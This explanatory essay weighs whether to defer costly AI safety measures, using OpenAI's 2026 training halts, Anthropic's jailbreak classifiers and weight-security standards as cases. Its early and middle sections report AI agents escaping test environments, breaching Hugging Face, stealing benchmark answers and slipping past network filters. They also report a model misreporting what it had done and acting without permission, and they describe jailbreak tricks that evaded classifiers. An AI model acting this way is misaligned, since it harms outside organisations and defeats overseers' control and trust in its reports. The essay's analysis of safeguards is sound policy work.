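# Whether to Defer Costly Safety Measures in AI Development

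## What deferring a safety measure means

A safety measure is any step that lowers the chance or size of harm from AI, from a safeguard on one model to a halt in development. A developer can monitor its models more closely, hold back a release, rebuild its security or pause training. A legislature can require audits or cap the speed of development. The stronger measures tend to be expensive. Deferring a measure means deciding to take it later than one could, with or without a stated condition for taking it.

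OpenAI faced this decision in the summer of 2026. In July two of its models, one of them unreleased, broke out of a sealed test environment and reached the open internet. As Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, the models then breached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and stole the answers to the cybersecurity benchmark OpenAI was running on them. Separately, early evidence suggested that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have hacking abilities in the "Critical" tier, the highest in OpenAI's safety rules. The company could keep training while it improved its monitoring, or stop until the monitoring was better. It stopped for two weeks. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it halted reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward)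 on the models it meant to release next while staff hardened the test environments and extended the monitoring. The largest planned run stayed on hold after that.

### What a measure costs today

Present disruption is the harm caused by taking a measure now: lost revenue, delayed benefits, idle equipment, lost position against rivals, and political conflict. OpenAI's decision shows how these harms differ.

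Monitoring costs money for as long as it runs. OpenAI's detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass worrying cases to slower, more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI estimated that this added roughly 20 percent to the computing power spent running the monitored models, which is much less than 20 percent of the company's total computing. Security is expensive mainly to set up. Engineers had to isolate untrusted code, cut research systems off from the internet and remove shared services that an attacker could exploit. OpenAI described the expense and delay as great but gave no figure. An auditing body also has setup costs, because auditors must be hired and trained before they can inspect anything. Safety measures can also delay work, and OpenAI went two weeks without its main training runs. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026)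 reports that by November the company had also held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, and that its new safety reviews were slowing releases generally.

The sorting matters because deferral saves different things in each case. Deferring monitoring for a month saves that month's spending permanently, while deferring a security rebuild only postpones the spending, unless the rebuild turns out to be unnecessary. Lost time is the hardest to value, because the value of two weeks depends on what competitors do in that time.

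Spending money and effort is often irreversible, meaning impossible or very difficult to undo, and so are some harms. Supporters of deferral use the word to describe wasted engineering work, while opponents use it to describe a catastrophe.

### Four choices

A company training at full speed today may have rejected a safety measure or may be halfway through preparing one, and outsiders may not be able to tell which. This section separates four choices that public debate often conflates.

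One can act now, as OpenAI did when it stopped training, and bear the whole disruption at once.

One can prepare now and act later, starting early on whatever takes long to build and leaving the most disruptive part until it is needed. The reason is lead time, the time between deciding on a measure and having it work. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of AI companies took this position when they asked for the means to slow development without asking anyone to slow down. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, endorsed their statement and complained that its opponents ignored the distinction between preparing to slow down and slowing down. Before the Hugging Face breach, he had held two compatible views, that forcing companies to slow was premature and that laying the groundwork was urgent.

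A developer can also defer a measure until a trigger is met, meaning a condition written down in advance that then requires the measure. OpenAI had pledged to pause development if a model reached its "critical" tier, until it could build better controls. Its monitoring rules contain a smaller trigger. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. This rule is much more precise than the pledge because it sets a time limit and a default action, whereas someone still has to decide whether a model has reached the critical tier. Nolan reported that several outside experts believed the July breach may have crossed that threshold, but OpenAI had not confirmed it. In August the company would say only that Astra "may" meet the threshold.

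Lastly, one can postpone a measure without setting a condition for adopting it. When reporters asked US President Donald Trump in September 2026 whether the industry should slow down or face regulation, he accepted that some rules were needed but named none, according to the Associated Press's *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). Such a position requires no action now, and no later event can show that its holder missed the moment to act. It may still be right if the measure is a bad one, but then it would be clearer to call it a refusal.

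Someone judging a deferral can usually tell these apart by asking what the decision-maker is spending on the measure today and what would have to happen for the measure to start.

### Hazard, and why time alone is not safety

Whether waiting is dangerous depends on where the danger comes from. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has modelled AI slowdowns with a tool that economists already use for environmental catastrophes. The hazard is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, gives the example of a constant hazard of 0.01 a month. Over a year the monthly hazards add up to 0.12, and the probability of a catastrophe within the year is

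1 − e^(−0.12) ≈ 0.113,

or about 11 percent. The answer falls a little short of 12 percent because the later months only matter if the earlier ones passed safely.

Gan follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom in dividing the hazard into two kinds. State hazard builds up the longer a model of a given capability runs, because the model has more chances to do damage. Step hazard comes from each advance to a stronger model, however long the advance takes, because nobody yet knows how the new model will behave. A pause suspends step hazard, but state hazard continues to build up.

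Suppose a developer's current model carries a state hazard of 0.01 a month, and the move to its successor carries a total step hazard of 0.06. If the move takes six months, the cumulative hazard is 0.06 + 0.06 = 0.12, or the same 11 percent as before. If the developer stretches the move over twelve months and learns nothing in the extra time, the total rises to 0.18, or about 16 percent. Suppose instead that the developer pauses for six months before a six-month move, which adds 0.06 of state hazard, and that safety research during the pause halves every later hazard. The total is again 0.06 + 0.06 = 0.12. With these invented numbers, the pause reduces the total hazard only if the research more than halves the later hazards.

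How much a month of safety research lowers later hazard is its safety productivity. In Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the hazard at any moment is

(h + k × speed) × e^(−S),

where h is the state hazard, k is the danger per unit of capability gained, and S is the accumulated stock of safety knowledge. Gan's baseline has a year of ordinary safety research adding about 1.03 to S, which cuts the hazard at every later capability level to about 36 percent of what it would have been. That figure comes from fitting the model to forecasters' judgments about risk. Nobody has measured safety productivity, as Gan himself stresses, and a great deal in the argument over deferral hangs on it.

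Two more terms concern speed. Pacing is deliberately limiting how fast the most capable AI systems improve, without necessarily stopping. A lead is how many months a developer or country could stand still before its closest rival caught up. This is longer than the gap between them at a given moment might suggest. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose estimates Gan borrows, puts the leading country four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, but thinks the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader halted. (Lead time, despite the name, has nothing to do with rivals.)

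### The case for deferring and the case against

People who favour deferral point out that the cost of a measure is certain and falls today, while the danger is a matter of judgment. Waiting therefore has option value, the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known. Early rules may also aim at the wrong thing. OpenAI is rewriting a safety document that mostly dates from 2023, when many of the dangers in it were theoretical, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Its monitoring had also focused on the workloads it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which a model could use tools. A law with the same gaps would have been harder to correct. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House, warned that an emergency session of Congress to regulate AI would mean losing the race to China. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, thinks a collective measure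 is unnecessary because legal liability already gives each company a reason to train its models safely, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*.

However, waiting keeps a choice open only if it can still be made later. The catastrophe in Gan's models is an irreversible loss of human control over AI, and a late pause cannot undo risks that people have already taken. Delay is riskier still because safety measures take time to put in place. In mid-August, a significant number of OpenAI's research workloads were still waiting to move to secure environments, even though the company was working on its own systems, with its own engineers and every incentive to hurry. An agreement between governments would surely take longer. Deferral can also become a habit. An uncertain risk and a certain cost are good reasons to wait this month and will probably look just as good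 next month, so a decision-maker who has not written down a condition for acting may never act. None of this shows that a particular measure works, and adopting a measure early does not help if it doesn't work.

### Calls to slow down, 2023 to 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published the first call for a pause that drew worldwide attention. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. More than 31,000 people signed, but the companies kept building. Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, still thinks a pause made little sense then, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much. In 2025 the institute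 went further and called for a prohibition on superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities) until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be built safely and strong public support for building it. Unusually, this demand states in writing the conditions for ending the measure.

On July 28, 2026, about a week after news of the Hugging Face breach, 1,224 employees of leading AI developers published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. A count that thezvi reproduced put the signatories at about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's.

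They turned to government because, according to Axios in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), no laboratory believed it could risk slowing down alone. Events in August partly supported this. When OpenAI announced its two-week pause, Anthropic answered that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that would call for one, and Axios noted that neither company was actually stopping.

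On September 12, Amodei (2026) went further than the employees had, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must immediately slow the rate at which they improve their models. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet. He proposed first placing outside evaluators inside each company, which Anthropic would accept at once, then setting common limits among companies in democratic countries, and then seeking agreement with authoritarian governments. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him. Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips, did not.

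Trump rejected the idea the next day. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters, and on September 14 he wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI, as WYSO reported in *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). But his adviser David Sacks told the companies to slow down if their unreleased models scared them, and to stop pretending they needed permission. Members of Congress also disagreed, according to *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles* in Hürriyet Daily News. The House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, urged immediate action, and another Democrat, Ro Khanna, called for a full pause on self-improving AI, while Johnson wanted to avoid panic and hold a meeting with the industry.

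The Chinese government also reacted badly, though it objected less to slowing down than to the rest of Amodei's essay, in which he urged Washington to keep advanced chips out of China so that American companies could slow down without losing their lead. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and said all parties should work together on AI, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Nobody had offered Beijing terms for slowing down, so it would go too far to call this response a refusal.

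Later that month Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, with talks on AI to follow in November. At the same time, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). On September 29 six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred name for AI. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits, but Gan points out that it carries no penalties and sets no limit on how fast they develop, so the companies still decided their own pace.

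## Estimating what the measure would cost now

Because companies still decide their own pace, the first estimate of a measure's cost usually comes from the company that would bear it, and outsiders can check very little of that estimate. The best evidence so far comes from OpenAI, which halted work three times between July and September 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its AI development over safety. By November, OpenAI was describing such halts as part of how it paces its models.

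### Three halts at OpenAI

Training resumed in stages, so the length of the summer halt depends on which runs one counts. On July 20 OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Some training soon resumed under tighter security while the two-week halt in reinforcement learning continued. On August 7 OpenAI put further restrictions on Astra because of its hacking abilities. The largest run did not restart until August 28, and some small experimental runs were still on hold on September 1, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra began rolling out to customers in early September.

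The September pause followed another escape. On September 20 an agent in training, which was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web, found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's safety case (its written argument that the training was safe) had assumed the model could not get online. The company stopped that run and then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. Training resumed on October 1, eleven days after the escape, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported. In the meantime OpenAI had teams of its own agents attack the research environment, and fixed the flaws they found.

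On September 28 OpenAI also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was not one of the models in the training pause. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). She told the *Wall Street Journal*, in remarks quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, that the new model was more often dishonest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and had not done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November (thezvi, *AI #195*), so customers got their next upgrade perhaps a month later than OpenAI had planned.

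OpenAI's announcements of these halts include no dollar totals, but they contain enough detail to work through the costs item by item.

### The cost checklist

A cost estimate should cover at least the five items below. For each, it matters who pays, whether the cost is a net loss or a transfer to someone else, and whether it ends when the measure ends.

| Cost | Who bears it | Real loss or transfer? | Does it end with the measure? |
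|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue forgone | The developer and its shareholders | A transfer where customers buy from a rival, otherwise a loss | Yes, except for customers who have left |
| Idle equipment | Whoever is paying for the chips | A real loss, but only for chips with no other useful work | Yes |
| Benefits that reach users later | Customers and the people they serve | A real loss | Mostly, though new safeguards may go on slowing users down |
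| Position lost to rivals | The developer | Mostly a transfer | Not necessarily |
| Effects on investors and the economy | Shareholders, lenders, suppliers, workers | Mixed | Not necessarily |

The revenue lost by delaying a model is easy to overestimate. The company keeps selling the old model, so it loses only the extra money the new one would have earned. GPT-6.1 Astra would have succeeded a model less than a month old. Altman said cancelling it was a normal business decision because the model would not have been good for users. If he was right, it would have earned less than an estimate might assume.

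Published figures mislead most about equipment. In the week after the August 7 restrictions, OpenAI cut the computing chips (GPUs) allocated to Astra-class models by 59.2 percent. The allocation to other models rose by about 17 percent, which offset most of the decline, according to Help Net Security's summary of a post by OpenAI. The News International's *OpenAI reveals how much researchers spend on AI coding* (2026) covered the same post but gave only the 59.2 percent figure, so a reader might well think that more than half of the company's chips were idle.

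Those two percentages put a ceiling on the loss. Call the Astra-class allocation before the cut A and everything else B. The net fall was then

0.592A − 0.17B.

If "most" means at least half, 0.17B was at least 0.296A. A was then at most about 36 percent of the total, and the net fall was at most about 11 percent. If the other models absorbed four-fifths of the freed chips, the net fall was only about 3 percent. The cost was somewhat higher than the cost of the idle chips alone, because the reassigned chips were presumably doing work that OpenAI valued less.

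The estimated cost of a pause should include the value of the work that the chips would have done, but not a share of the company's total computing bill. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reported that OpenAI had raised its estimate of its total computing bill by more than 40 percent between February and July. Much of a commitment like that falls due whether or not a particular model is training, so it is not a cost of the pause.

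OpenAI decided never to resume training the model that escaped in September, so most of the computing power spent on that run is wasted. With GPT-6.1 Astra, it hopes to keep the base model and use further reinforcement learning to turn it into later GPT-6 models. Headlines about a "scrapped" model do not distinguish between these cases, though the difference in cost could be very large.

Other costs continue after training restarts. OpenAI spent a vast amount of computing power having agents search for weaknesses in its training environments, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reported that OpenAI has reserved substantial computing power to continue this search. It also had to build an offline copy of the web, because its most advanced models now train without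 live internet access. OpenAI would have faced these costs even if it had installed the new safeguards without stopping training.

Safety measures also burden users. OpenAI warned before Astra's release that its safety checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. At first, only a small group of testers would get the model's advanced security abilities, and defenders would get wider access later. These restrictions are a loss for people trying to fix software before someone attacks it. That loss began when the delay ended, so an estimate that stops at the release date will leave it out.

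Competitive position is the item companies worry about most and the hardest to estimate. In thezvi's view, the cancelled release left Anthropic in a strong position with its Opus 5.5 model. A customer who moves to Anthropic is a loss to OpenAI's shareholders, but the customer still gets a capable model and Anthropic gets the money. The public therefore has reason to care mainly if the rival that gains is less careful. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), Anthropic made a version of that argument in February 2026, when it withdrew its commitment to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to control them.

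### What a slowdown could do to the economy

A general slowdown in AI development might affect national output, though a two-week pause at one company does not. NDTV's *AI's Wobbly House Of Cards Puts Markets And US Economy At Risk*, a Bloomberg report from September 2026, makes a serious case for caution about a general slowdown. Bloomberg's economists estimate that AI-related investment supplied about half of the United States' roughly 2 percent growth over the previous year. The companies in the S&P 500 share index have gained nearly $33 trillion in value since late 2022, and the vast majority of that gain belongs to firms whose future is tied to AI. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta expect to invest more than $1 trillion in 2027 alone, and they have almost $2.4 trillion of commitments for expenses such as leases and energy. Their spare cash is running out, so they increasingly have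 to borrow or sell shares, and interest rates are rising.

Anthony Saglimbene, chief market strategist at the investment firm Ameriprise, argued that if AI development slows, investment will probably slow too, and investors will have to lower their profit expectations for every company in the AI supply chain. A slowdown would also hurt people who didn't choose to bet on AI, including builders, power suppliers and ordinary savers with index funds.

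Growth measures the change in spending. AI investment's half of the 2 percent growth is one percentage point. If that investment stopped rising and stayed at its present level, the point would disappear, even though companies would still be building as many data centres as before. The economy would grow by about 1 percent before any knock-on effects, which would hurt but would not be a collapse. A fall in investment would be worse.

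The $33 trillion market gain is even easier to misuse. A share price is the market's estimate of future profits, so counting both the lost profits and the fall in share prices counts the same loss twice. Falling prices also don't destroy the data centres. The lasting harm comes when borrowers default, firms abandon half-built projects and people lose their jobs, and the size of the market gain is a poor guide to how much of that to expect.

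The September calls did not provide a clean test either. An index of chipmakers' shares was 19 percent below its June 22 peak when Bloomberg reported on it, but Amodei did not publish his essay until September 12. Bloomberg partly blamed the dispute for ending a tentative recovery, not for the whole decline. The Nasdaq 100, an index heavy in technology companies, had already fallen 11 percent between early June and late July. On August 29 Torsten Slok, the chief economist at Apollo, warned that it could fall by as much as half if AI spending did not pay off. The chip index had also doubled earlier in the year, so even after its fall it was roughly 60 percent above where it began.

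Saglimbene had said that "all bets are off" if Anthropic delayed its share offering. Anthropic did not delay. On November 19 it raised about $81 billion and its shares closed up 17 percent on the first day, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. Investors were evidently willing to buy into a company whose head had asked the whole industry to slow down. This is weak evidence about how they would react to a binding limit, because they may not have believed the industry would slow down, given President Trump's opposition.

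The cost of a safety measure depends heavily on what it limits. The Indian Express reported that Amodei proposed checkpoints, which a model could pass only with evidence that it was safe enough for its level of capability. He also suggested considering limits on the computing power used for training. Checkpoints might barely reduce demand for chips, and the monitoring and testing they require would add to it. A cap on training compute would hurt chipmakers directly. Counting the whole AI boom as the cost of "slowing down" ignores these differences between measures.

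The exposure is a reason to defer if there is a good chance that the slowdown will never be needed, because waiting might then avoid the whole cost. But if some limit is likely to come eventually, another year of waiting adds another trillion dollars of investment that depends on fast progress, with more of it borrowed. A forced halt after a catastrophe would then hit a larger and more indebted industry without warning, whereas a gradual limit announced early would let companies change their plans for whatever they had not yet built.

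Early notice would let companies avoid some construction and borrowing, but it would not protect share prices, since investors would mark them down on the day of the announcement. The exposure is therefore a strong argument against an abrupt general halt but a fairly weak one for delaying a gradual limit. It is almost irrelevant to a pause as short as OpenAI's.

### Delayed benefits and outsiders' costs

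An estimate of what a delay would cost should separate benefits that would be lost from those that would only arrive later, which people often count as lost too. If a new model would be worth $100 million a month more to its users than the old one, a one-month delay costs them $100 million, not the model's entire value. The figure grows if every later model also slips by a month, so an estimator should ask whether the developer can catch up. Some benefits are lost if they come too late. A security tool can't stop an attack that has already happened, and a patient may die waiting for a treatment that faster AI progress would have produced sooner.

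Estimates also tend to leave out the effects on outsiders. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI reviewed its models' past activity and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions involving its agents, The Straits Times reported. Those organisations bore some of the consequences of safeguards OpenAI had not yet put in place. Outsiders can also benefit from a halt. While testing its defences, OpenAI found that attackers could exploit a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that much popular web software uses, to run their own code on other people's systems. OpenAI disclosed the flaw, and Brotli's developers released corrected versions. The search used OpenAI's computing power and research time, but much of the benefit went to others. A developer that counts only the effects on itself will therefore tend to overrate deferral, because it will count the weeks it loses to a safety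 measure but not a break-in at another company.

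## Finding out whether delay makes the measure cheaper or dearer

Knowing what a measure costs today is little help in deciding whether to defer it without an estimate of what it would cost later. People who want to defer usually assume the cost will fall because technology improves, while people who want to act now usually assume it will rise because problems grow. Either can be right, and for some measures, one part gets cheaper while another gets more expensive.

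### What moves the cost

Better techniques are the plainest reason for a cost to fall, as when engineers get the same protection from less computing. Better aim also helps, because a safeguard that stops fewer harmless requests burdens fewer people. The differences can be large even between models from one company. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic's Claude models had to screen biological sequences for danger. Claude Sonnet 5 declined to engage with 83 percent of the toxins and 38 percent of the harmless sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 declined 76 percent of the toxins but under 7 percent of the harmless sequences, so a biologist using it would lose far less work for roughly the same caution. (A model that declines has not necessarily recognised a danger, so these figures measure the burden better than the protection.)

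Computing gets cheaper too, but cheaper chips reduce the cost of both a monitor and the model it watches, so OpenAI's monitoring would still add about 20 percent. They make more difference to jobs of a fixed size, such as putting each new model through a set list of tests. AI systems can also do some of the work, as OpenAI's agents did in September when they searched its research environment for flaws, and stronger models may make safety research more productive.

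Delay also pushes the cost up. If a measure takes two years to put in place, no amount of money will deliver it in six months. A team in a hurry has to run steps in parallel and skip trials, which costs more and tends to produce worse work. Staff and customers come to depend on the unsafe design, and somebody has to move them off it later. Opposition grows as well. For example, the investors who bought Anthropic's shares in November now have a new reason to resist limits on its growth.

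Publishing a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, is an extreme case because anyone can keep a copy, and the developer's later safeguards won't reach those copies. A measure can also stop working before anyone adopts it. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in December 2026 that models' visible reasoning is becoming less dependable for oversight, so a measure that relies on reading it may not stay available.

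### Savings from the calendar and savings from work

Some costs fall whatever the decision-maker does. For example, chip makers will sell faster chips next year whether or not a particular AI company puts off its monitoring. Other costs fall only if somebody works to reduce them, and a company that defers that work along with the measure will face the same bill next year.

Suppose a measure costs 100 today. Over the next year cheaper computing will take 20 percent off, and a research team that costs 5 could take another 40 percent off what remains. The company's growth will meanwhile add 30 in systems that it must rebuild. If the company waits and does nothing, the measure will cost

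100 × 0.8 + 30 = 110.

If it waits and pays for the team, the total is

100 × 0.8 × 0.6 + 30 + 5 = 83.

The numbers are invented, and they leave out the risk to people during the year. But the same length of delay saves money in only one of the two cases. A proposal to defer a measure until it gets cheaper should therefore include a budget for making it cheaper, unless the cost will fall without that spending.

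### A safeguard that became much cheaper

Anthropic's defences against jailbreaks are the best-documented case of a falling cost. A jailbreak is a way of wording requests that gets a model past its safety training. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) guarded a model with two smaller ones, one checking the user's request and the other checking the answer as the model wrote it. They trained both on examples another model had generated from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content. In an automated test, the guarded system refused more than 95 percent of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14 percent without the guards. The guards increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7 percent and refusals in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

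Attackers got round this design by scattering a dangerous question through harmless-looking computer code, or by getting the model to disguise its answer, for instance by calling chemicals "food flavorings". Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, countered both with a single classifier that reads the question and the answer together. This first improvement roughly halved the rate at which attackers found serious weaknesses, but it raised the computing cost by 50%.

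The savings came next. The team put a small classifier in front of the large one, so that the large one had to examine only about a tenth of the traffic. They then replaced the small classifier with a probe, a simple calculation on numbers that the guarded model already produces as it writes. A probe costs almost nothing to run. They compared all four designs:

| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attack queries | Refusals in ordinary traffic |
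|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate checks on request and answer | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reads both together | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then large classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The computing required fell by more than 96 percent in about a year, and the system became harder to break. Refusals fell much less. Cunningham and colleagues measured a rate of 0.073 percent for the older design and 0.050 percent for the new one, a fall of about a third, and the final step raised refusals slightly. They compare the 0.050 percent with the 0.38 percent in the 2025 paper, which suggests a more than sevenfold improvement, but that comparison is not like for like. Even with an average this low, the few chemists and biologists whose ordinary work resembles what the classifiers look for can still be refused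 often.

Some of the saving came from better models, which Anthropic would have had anyway. The team cut the large classifier's cost about threefold by rebuilding it on a newer model and running it more efficiently. Even if all of that saving would have come with time, it only lowers the cost from 150 to 50. The remaining fall from 50 to 3.5, a factor of about 14, came from redesign. The redesign depended on having an earlier system to attack, since the team's testers had sent the older design 695,000 queries and found 13 serious weaknesses.

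A rival company, by contrast, can read the paper and start with the cheap design, so for that company the cost did fall over time. It would still have to train its own probe, because a probe works on the internal numbers of one particular model. Waiting in this way also depends on another company doing the work first. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes large gains across the field. The time testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on most dangerous questions, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. Yet protection still varied from company to company. The same amount of time had passed for all of them, so the difference probably lies in how much work each had done or copied.

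### A safeguard that takes years to build

Security against the theft of model weights is different. Once a thief has copied the weights, the developer can't get them back, and the thief can run the model without the developer's safeguards. In 2024 the research organisation RAND set out five levels of protection in *Securing AI Model Weights* and warned that if AI advanced quickly, adequate security would need investment "starting today". The highest level, Security Level 5 (SL5), is meant to withstand the most determined efforts of the most capable states.

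A task force of security specialists, including staff from the leading AI companies, has since turned that level into a draft standard. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion, and covers only the requirements with long lead times. A developer would need windowless buildings shielded against stray radio signals, a network with no outside connections, and staff who have passed deep background checks. It would also need AI chips that protect the model's weights even when an attacker controls the host computer. Current chips fall short of this. Chip makers take years to develop such features, and a customer who asks after the design stage is too late to influence them.

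The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, which it says "requires starting now". It also wants companies that have prepared to be able to switch on the full protection within six months of deciding to. A company that has not prepared would presumably also need years for construction and chip design. These dates are targets set by people who want companies to invest, and nobody has yet built an SL5 facility to check them against. The target date does not seem to be moving earlier on its own. In the May 2025 talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) gave the goal as three years, ideally less, which would have meant the spring of 2028. Ten months later the target was no earlier, and possibly later, even though a growing group was working on the problem.

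A company may need the measure before it is ready. The standard is mainly for a company approaching fully automated AI research, and it cites OpenAI's expectation of having automated researchers by 2028. That timetable leaves no room for delay. A company that starts a year late might pay no more for its buildings, but it would spend an extra year holding models that a hostile state could steal.

A company that waits would probably pay more, because it would keep building in the meantime. Under the draft, each group of machines with direct access to protected weights must sit in a single facility, and large transfers between facilities must travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues admit that this could make training across several sites infeasible. A company that spends the next two years spreading its training over distant data centres would then have to change its training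 methods as well as its buildings. The largest technology companies are building so fast that even one year's delay could add a great deal of construction unsuited to the draft's requirements.

The buildings, chips and staff vetting for SL5 cannot wait, but not every part should start at once. Reliable detection of poisoned training data is still an unsolved research problem, and a company that bought a system now might have to replace it. The draft also leaves open whether encrypted long-distance links can withstand a state attacker. Daily restrictions, such as escorts, a ban on wireless devices and a rule against working alone in a protected area, can wait until the protection is switched on, because starting them early would cost a lot and shorten the lead time very little.

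Some of the preparation is outside the companies' control. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, called for a White House-led effort over two to three years to make SL5 possible. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that some measures to protect the ideas behind AI models might need government support and years of preparation. They leave each organisation to judge which ideas are worth the expense, which is sensible because protecting everything at this level would leave a company little time for other work.

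### Late fixes in software

People who favour early action often cite a rule from software engineering that a mistake can cost up to 100 times more to fix late in a project than at the start. If the rule applied to AI safety, deferral would almost never be worthwhile.

In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) looked for the evidence behind the rule that software problems get harder to fix the longer they are left. Nearly every citation led back to one engineer, Barry Boehm, and especially to his 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*, which drew on large systems from the 1970s. A 2004 report listed nine sources for the rule, but only Boehm's book used real project data. Several of the others were made-up examples.

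They then tested the rule on 171 projects from 2006 to 2014, whose developers had logged their working time and mistakes. The typical design mistake took 11 minutes to fix at the design review and 13 minutes in system testing, near the end of the project. For requirements mistakes, the time rose from 13 minutes to 24. The only statistically clear increase was for planning mistakes, which took 8 minutes at the earliest review and 24 in the first round of code tests. That threefold rise is worth avoiding, but it is much smaller than a hundredfold one.

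The study is limited in scope. Its data stop before delivery to the customer, half the projects lasted 61 days or less, and the typical team had six people. All the teams followed a disciplined method that catches many mistakes before anyone writes code. Menzies and colleagues accept that the old rule may still hold for the basic architecture of very large systems. In their example of an aircraft carrier, engineers can keep revising the radar display software, but a bad early decision about the ship may be too expensive to reverse.

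That distinction carries over to AI fairly well. A jailbreak classifier is like the radar display, because it sits beside the model and Anthropic could replace it several times without rebuilding anything else. A sealed network or a secure chip is more like the ship. The limit on the data matters most for open-weight models, because the developer can't fix anything after publishing them. Repair time also excludes any harm the flaw caused before it was fixed. OpenAI may have closed some of its security gaps quickly once it found them, but that did not undo what its agents had already done to outsiders.

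So people arguing about AI should not cite the hundredfold rule as an established law. The 171 projects are equally poor evidence that a company can secure its data centres late at no extra cost.

### Late cuts in climate policy

Climate economists have argued about deferral for longer and in more detail. In *Economic and Environmental Choices in the Stabilization of Atmospheric CO2 Concentrations*, Wigley, Richels and Edmonds (1996) proposed new routes to the final carbon dioxide levels that other scientists had already used as targets, with emissions rising for longer and then falling more steeply.

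The IPCC's *Stabilization of Atmospheric Greenhouse Gases* (1997), a technical paper from the United Nations' climate panel, explains why cutting emissions later might cost less. Power stations last for decades, and replacing them when they wear out is cheaper than scrapping them early. Clean technology should improve. Economists also discount future spending, so a dollar spent in 2040 counts for less than a dollar spent now. Cutting later also allows somewhat more carbon to be emitted in total by 2100, because the oceans and plants have longer to absorb early emissions.

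The size of that last advantage depends on the target. For a final level of 550 parts per million, the later route allows 14 percent more carbon emissions between 1991 and 2100 than the earlier one (990 billion tonnes compared with 870 billion). For 450 parts per million, it allows only 3 percent more (650 billion compared with 630 billion), so a strict target leaves hardly any room for delay. The later route also causes extra warming, which a comparison of energy costs leaves out. Until about 2050, the planet warms more on the later route to 550 parts per million than on the earlier route to 750.

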